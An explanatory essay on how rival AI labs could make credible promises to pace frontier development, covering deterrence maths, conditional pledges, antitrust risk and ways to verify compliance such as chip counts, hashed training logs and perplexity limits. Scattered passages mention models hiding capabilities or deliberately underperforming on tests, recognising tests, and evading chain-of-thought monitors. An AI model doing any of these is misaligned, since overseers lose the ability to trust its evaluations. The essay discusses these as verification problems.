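The condition also covers a lab that plans to cheat until someone catches it, because that lab faces the same comparison in every round. In an assurance game, T is smaller than R, so the condition's right-hand side is negative. Each lab then holds back even if q is zero, provided it expects the other to do the same.

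With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ:

| Weight of the next round (δ) | Lowest detection chance that works (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 0.11 |
| 0.6 | About 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| Below 0.5 | None is high enough |

A patient lab will keep its promise if it expects its rival to catch one breach in nine. An impatient lab must expect its rival to catch two in three, and a very impatient lab will cheat even if it is certain to be caught.

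A round is how long a lab can cheat before its rival has a chance to find out and respond, so shorter rounds help. If δ is 0.6 for a year, a single yearly check would need a 67% chance of catching a cheating lab. For a quarter, δ is about 0.88, and each check would need only about a 14% chance. Four such checks would catch a lab that cheated all year about 44% of the time, which is still less than the 67% needed with a yearly check.

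The formula leaves out false alarms, which would permanently end cooperation even between honest labs. Labs could agree to resume cooperating after a period of racing, but this milder penalty would deter cheating less, so they would need a higher q.

### Why a decisive lead makes promises weaker

The weight δ also depends on how likely a next round is. Suppose a lab values each round at 95% of the one before, but thinks there is a 40% chance per round that someone will pull so far ahead that nobody else's response matters. Its δ is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, and the necessary q is about 0.75. If it thinks the chance is 50%, δ drops to 0.475, and even certain detection won't deter it from cheating.

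Cheating may also create the decisive lead. The lab then gains more from cheating, which raises T, and has less to fear from detection because its rival can no longer catch up.

Labs worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and this gives them a particular reason to expect such a lead. A lab that expects to reach this point within months has little reason to care about its rivals' goodwill afterwards. Its promise to slow down is therefore least reliable as it nears this stage, which is when people most want it to slow down.

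Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said in November that the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, and that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months. While leads stay this short, a lab that cheats can expect to need its rivals' cooperation again. An early agreement to limit automated AI research would help keep leads short, so it might do more to make later promises reliable than an agreement on release dates.

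### Promises to slow down if others do

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued on 3 June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

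Anthropic justified its conditions by arguing that pausing alone would mostly change who was in front, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. But if every lab made the same conditional promise, they could all keep it and go on racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped can prevent anyone from stopping.

Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down if its rivals did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, calls this a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of the rivals will never slow down. That is too dismissive if the labs are in an assurance game, where each needs to know that the others would slow down too. The wording is still weak, because Anthropic stated an expectation and did not bind itself.

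An older promise by OpenAI is vaguer. Its charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026) objects in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter contains no measurable criteria. Rivals can't rely on OpenAI's promise if they can't tell when it applies.

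Labs could make conditional promises more useful by modeling them on treaties that take effect once enough countries have ratified them. Each lab could deposit a signed commitment with a government, and all the commitments would take effect on the same day once, say, four labs had signed. No lab would then have to stop first, but they would still need checks to make sure nobody restarted in secret.

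### Going first

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic moved staff to safety work and said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. It also paused general release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day wait before using each new one for research aimed at making future models more capable. None of these commitments depended on what its rivals did. Smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

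The direct effect is probably small, because six weeks is much less time than forecasters at the AI Futures Project think is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that an international deal is probably needed.

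The 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model, so its effects can add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

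The estimate depends on an uncertain model of how AI speeds up research, but it is still a strong reason not to treat a short delay by one lab as much of a safety measure on its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He judges that Anthropic has offered to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when it needs to stop the car.

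A lab can also persuade rivals to slow down by slowing down first. For this to work, the slowdown should involve a sacrifice that a lab planning to race wouldn't make, and rivals have to be able to see it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one.

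According to the same post, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also makes the November announcement less of a new concession.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood described how such gestures between the United States and the Soviet Union could build on one another. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other to respond in kind. The concession should be easy to check and too small to endanger the side that makes it. If the other side does so, the next step can be larger. If it takes advantage of the concession, the first side answers in proportion and leaves the offer open.

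President Kennedy made a similar promise in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. His promise took effect immediately, whereas Anthropic's June promise would take effect only after others had stopped. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty can't be credited to Kennedy's promise alone, because he announced treaty talks in the same speech.

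Small steps help because a lab that cheats on one gains little but risks all the later cooperation. Suppose δ is 0.6 and a lab would gain 0.2 instead of 2 by cheating on the first step, while losing the whole arrangement would still cost it 2 per round. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 67% to about 7%. That chance rises again as the steps get bigger, so labs would have to use the early steps to build better checks. If they expected the final step to fail, even the early steps would be worth less.

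Anthropic's measures only partly fit Osgood's plan. They are public and Anthropic can sustain them, but a rival would find them hard to check. Within hours OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become, which partly answers Anthropic's move but does not match its delay. A better next step might be for Anthropic to offer to extend its wait from 14 days to 30 if one named rival adopted the 14-day rule and let an outside evaluator confirm its compliance.

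Amodei also relies on a slower kind of imitation, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could spread a rule that is easy to follow. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's staying near the front also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. The objection is especially strong for pacing, because a lab can't easily set an example of slowing down while it stays near the front.

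### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

A lab that slows down on its own raises little concern under American competition law, but an agreement between rivals to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason", but treat some as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. These include bare agreements between competitors to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a pacing agreement the same way, in which case a safety motive would be unlikely to make it legal.

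Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI labs more leniently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers, but doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to test this in court. A company that loses such a case can owe triple damages.

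The legal risk depends on how the labs design a pause. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would pause related work until safety precautions were in place. Felstead considers such a pause fairly safe if each lab decides for itself, and risky if the labs sign an agreement. The risk is intermediate if each lab contracts separately with a shared auditor. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

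Labs can be sued over a joint slowdown without signing an agreement. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs also cite the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. They argue that a collective slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, but don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

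The case shows how easily a slowdown can attract a lawsuit, though not that the plaintiffs will win. It also creates a problem for anyone who wants to follow Osgood's approach, because a public invitation followed by matching replies is much of what the plaintiffs call a conspiracy.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

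Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate work on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views, but adds that existing government policy on sharing information about cyberattacks doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

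The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the government for clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead argued in March that fear of a lawsuit can deter even lawful cooperation. Felstead noted that an existing law on joint research offers some protection but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggested that Congress could add a narrow, time-limited exception for safety.

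In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded generally opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested that labs ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells a company how the department views a specific plan.

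The middle position seems right for a narrow plan, such as a shared auditor with fixed tests. A letter would reassure the labs about federal prosecutors and require them to write down their plans. But it would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, so it may not be enough for a full pause.

A law that required every lab to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, as Felstead points out, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new frontier model for AI research. Under such a law, no American lab would have to slow down first or guess whether its American rivals would follow, although foreign labs could carry on. The law could also penalize cheating, which would reduce T, the payoff from cheating, so a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

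## Ways to check a rival's promises without seeing its secrets

Penalties don't deter a lab that expects to get away with cheating, so labs that want to rely on each other need ways to detect broken promises. At present they mostly have each other's word. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They add that OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Its competitors, in turn, can't tell whether OpenAI's pause happened or what it covered.

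Verification means gathering evidence that a party's claim is true or its promise kept, without relying on the party's word. In 2020, OpenAI and outside co-authors asked how a developer could check that its competitors weren't cutting corners, and listed ten mechanisms, including outside audits, secure hardware and precise measurement of computing power. Most work since then has focused on making such checks possible without revealing model weights, data or training methods.

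### What a promise has to specify

A promise to "slow down" is too vague to check. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and asks which research activities it would restrict and above what threshold. A checkable promise needs to answer both questions and also specify its start and end dates, any exceptions, and who will do the measuring.

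| What the lab limits | Example | Evidence of a breach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No training run above 10²⁵ operations before July | Chips, electricity use or training logs that add up to more | Better methods get more out of the same chips |
| Capability | No model that scores above an agreed level | An inspector's tests of the best internal model | The model may hide what it can do |
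| Internal use | No use of a new model for capabilities research for 14 days | Dated records of who queried it and what it wrote | Safety work and capabilities work can look alike |
| Release | No public access before an outside test | A product on sale that doesn't match the tested version | The lab can go on using the model itself |

A promise about release is the easiest to check, because customers will notice a new product. But such a promise would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. A lab can break a promise about capability by accident, since it often learns what a model can do only after training it.

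Promises about internal use are the hardest to check. Anthropic's 14-day rule lets staff use a new model immediately for alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts. If a model speeds up the software that runs safety experiments, that software may also speed up the next model's training. A rule that let only twenty named people query the model, and only for listed projects, would be cruder but much easier to check.

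### Counting chips and data centres

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make, so an inspector can start with the chips:

1. The makers report each chip's serial number and buyer.
2. Each lab declares which chips it owns or rents and where they are.
3. The inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips at short notice.
4. The inspector compares the declared chips with electricity use, cloud bills and satellite pictures, to look for data centres that the lab left out.

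Outsiders can detect large training runs far more easily than small ones. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak for Nvidia's H100, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 96,000 chips for a month and draw about 135 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 960 chips for the same time and draw 1.3 megawatts, so it could fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

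*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The limits are low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered it.

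A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had assumed they took many more. Illinois uses the same 10²⁶ figure to decide which developers must be audited, so its law would not cover a lab that reached the frontier without ever training a model that large.

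### Logs that a lab can't rewrite

Chip counts show how much computing a lab could do, but not what it did. To check what the lab did, an inspector needs its training logs and some assurance that nobody fabricated them afterwards.

A lab can hand over a cryptographic fingerprint (hash) of a file without revealing the file. The hash is a short number that a computer calculates from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same number, so the lab can't later swap the file for another.

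Yonadav Shavit built a system for verifying training around this idea in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. During training, the lab saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used in between, and deposits the fingerprints.
2. Software built into the chips occasionally records its own fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory.
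3. Later, the inspector picks some segments of the log at random. The lab opens those segments, on its own premises if it likes.
4. The inspector reruns each segment from its starting weights and checks that the result matches the saved weights at the end.
5. The inspector also collects fingerprints from a random sample of chips and checks that each belongs to a run in the log.

The method assumes that the lab deposits its fingerprints before it knows which segments the inspector will pick, and that nobody has tampered with the chips' software. It also assumes that rerunning a segment gives the same result. This isn't quite true, because different chips round numbers differently and the differences build up. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got exact matches across three types of chip by recording how the original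 run had rounded. Their largest model was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which is far smaller than a frontier model.

An inspector doesn't have to rerun much of the log. If a fraction *f* of the segments break the rule and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments break the rule, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. In a log of 100,000 segments, those checks would repeat only 0.3% of the lab's computing. If 0.1% of segments break the rule, the same 300 checks have a 26% chance, and the inspector would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

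Deterrence may take far fewer checks. In the earlier example of an impatient lab, a 14% chance of detection each quarter was enough to keep it honest. If 1% of segments broke the rule, 15 checks a quarter would give that chance.

Errors in the reruns change these figures. If a rerun detects a bad segment only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching a 1% breach, instead of 95%. If a rerun wrongly fails a good segment once in a thousand times, 300 checks of an accurate log have a 26% chance of raising a false alarm. The two labs should therefore agree in advance to repeat any failed check before either accuses the other.

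None of these checks can catch work that the lab kept off the log, even if the inspector reruns every logged segment instead of 300. A lab that plans to cheat will therefore do so off the log.

The log and the chip count therefore have to agree. Suppose a lab declares 50,000 chips for 90 days, which is 4.5 million chip-days, but its logs account for only 4.1 million. At the speed assumed earlier, the missing 400,000 chip-days could supply about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, fourteen times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. An honest lab will also have a gap because chips break and sit idle, so a dishonest lab can blame its own gap on repairs.

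A lab can also hide work in its data. If it secretly trains a powerful model on undeclared chips and uses that model to generate training data for the declared one, every segment of the log will pass. An inspector would have to ask where the data came from as well as what the lab did with it.

### Are the chips only serving users?

A lab that has promised to pause training will still want to run its existing models for customers. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives three examples of claims a lab might prove: that certain chips only run finished models, that the model they run passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds tools for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

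To check that chips are only serving users, an inspector could attach network taps to the cables to copy the traffic in and out. The lab would deposit a fingerprint of the model it says it is running. The inspector would then rerun a random sample of the recorded requests on that model, using a trusted computer, and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. If the chips spent half their time on secret training, the lab would have to explain why answers were missing or unusually slow.

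Checking a language model's output by running the model again is difficult because the output is partly random. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the original computer and the checking computer the same random numbers, so that any remaining differences come from rounding or cheating. With about 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed copy substituted for it. Detecting a training run hidden between requests is harder and would also require checks on the chips' timing, memory and power use.

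Amodo is piloting a combination of network taps and DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to cheat. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's article gives no detection rates for either project, and one rack is far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

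Even a perfect check of this kind has a serious gap, because much of modern training consists of running a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the lab then adjusts its weights towards the successful attempts. The attempts look like answers to customers, and the lab could adjust the weights somewhere else. Requests from AI agents that do research for the lab also look like customer requests. The check could show that a lab had not broken a ban on training with those chips, but it couldn't enforce the 14-day rule unless the inspector also knew who was sending the requests.

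### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab prove that a calculation on secret numbers gave a certain result without showing anyone the numbers, whereas an inspector who reruns part of a log has to see that part. The lab deposits cryptographic fingerprints of its weights and data, turns each step of the calculation into equations, and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying them all. The method relies on well-studied cryptography, and anyone can check the proof quickly, so no trusted inspector is needed.

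Producing the proof is extremely slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly. Proving training is even slower. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024), the proof took 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one step of a model with a trillion parameters would take almost three years on the same equipment. Even if the method were a thousand times faster, each step would take about a day, and training takes many thousands of steps.

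Zero-knowledge proofs would be practical for small calculations. A lab might deposit a fingerprint of the computing power used in each of its runs, then prove that the total for the quarter was below the limit without revealing the number or size of the runs. But this proves only that the lab's declared figures total less than the limit. Someone still has to check that those figures are accurate and that the lab declared every run.

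### What staff can report

Lab employees may know about work that isn't in any log. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce limits on research, because a new training method may leave hardly any trace in the chip records. An inspector could ask randomly chosen employees the same few questions, such as whether anyone had asked them to keep a run off the log. Random selection protects anyone who says yes, because the company can't infer anything from their being interviewed.

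Suppose 100 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance that anyone reports the run falls to 18%. IFP recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, whatever the reason, shows why staff may want that protection before they speak.

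Automation weakens this check even if the staff are brave. If AI agents do most of the work, only ten people need to know about the run, and each person's chance of reporting it is back at 2%, the chance of a report is again only 18%. Labs most want promises about automated research, which will have the fewest human witnesses. The agents' records may partly replace those witnesses if the lab can't edit them.

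Reports can also be malicious or mistaken, as when an employee takes an authorised safety run for a secret one. The inspector should therefore check the relevant records rather than treat a report as proof.

### An inspector whom both labs admit

Two labs could let the same inspector see both sets of secrets, instead of hiding everything behind cryptography, and report only whether each had kept its promise. The inspector would read the logs on each lab's premises and interview staff, and could follow up anything odd, which a fixed program can't do. On an agreed date, the inspector would tell each lab that the other had complied, that it had not, or that the inspector couldn't tell. Without that third answer, a lab that wanted to cheat could obstruct the inspection and avoid a finding against it.

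METR comes closest to being a shared inspector, with staff inside Anthropic and a narrower project at OpenAI. But neither lab appears to have asked METR to report on whether the other has kept a promise, and the labs' rules make that difficult. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from the embedded METR team because evaluators may also work for competitors, as a shared inspector would.

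Labs could reduce the risk of leaks by barring the inspector's staff from jobs at any lab for a year or two and by fixing the questions in advance. Without fixed questions, even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets. If a lab could repeatedly ask whether its rival's latest training run was above some limit, and choose a new limit each time, ten answers could narrow the size of that run to about a thousandth of the original range.

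The other weakness is that both labs depend on the same inspectors. If the inspectors are careless or too close to one lab, nobody else has the evidence to notice. Each lab could nominate half of the inspectors, so that some of the people reading its rival's logs would have a reason to be suspicious.

### Perplexity as a shared speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for labs to measure their progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that labs should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It also argues that they should agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

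For each token in a text the model hasn't seen, one looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log *p* over all *N* tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Labs measure loss after pretraining on a huge body of text and before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

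Models may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year. At the faster rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months. The acceleration might partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss, a concern that Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord.

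Perplexity has a clear advantage over counting chips because it falls when a lab finds a better pretraining method, even if the lab uses no more computing power. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure for pacing.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss makes a poor limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The capability score here is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports:

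| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

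Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the limit. A lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, with almost no drawback, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). For example, if the loss were measured on computer code, a lab might leave most code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards. An inspector could try to counter this by briefly training the model on similar text before measuring the loss, much as evaluators use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities.

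His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. It also found that its larger pretrained models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These scores are weak support, as Kaplan partly admits, because larger models may also be better at recognising tests.

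The two labs' positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is a good argument for OpenAI's view that pretraining needs its own limit. He would track loss, a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research, and he would want embedded auditors to confirm the figures.

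Those additions would catch more but be harder to enforce. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so it couldn't have shown whether the company had crossed a limit of 2 times. A model may also deliberately do badly on a capability test.

Labs' scores are also hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers them not directly comparable. Each lab uses its own test text and splits it into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200 and predict the passage equally well, but the first appears 20% better on average loss. The article also reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

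Dividing a model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would let labs with different tokenizers compare results. The labs would also need a common text that none of them had trained on. A shared inspector could keep the text secret, run it through each lab's model in a secure enclave, and report only whether the loss was above the limit. Each lab would have to deposit a fingerprint of the model it submitted and use its training log to show that its final product came from that model and not from a better one.

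### Two companies, or two hostile states

Two American labs already have a lot of evidence about each other. Their engineers change jobs, cloud companies keep billing records, and a court can order either lab to produce its records. To fake a training log, a lab would need several employees to commit something close to fraud and keep quiet about it. Ordinary software logs, a few hundred random checks and a shared inspector might therefore be enough to verify a modest promise, such as a six-month limit on the size of training runs, without new chips.

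Hostile states can't rely on any of this. A government that wants its labs to cheat can forge the bills, jail the whistleblower and put the data centre on a military base. Chinese and American officials would also have reason to suspect monitoring software in each other's chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want each country to be able to verify compliance for itself, using its own intelligence agencies as well as inspections, chip sales records and measurements of power use. IFP likewise recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation.

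*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them and some that rely on people. A state would have to defeat every layer to hide a large project. The paper concluded that much of the technology still had to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat.

The number of countries that take part also matters. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They concede that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't exist.

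Governments could test verification equipment before they agree on any limits. IFP proposes building shared hardware testbeds and a data centre designed from the start so that outsiders can verify what happens in it, and holding talks with China about verification. Nuclear history is a reason to start early. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years over how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.
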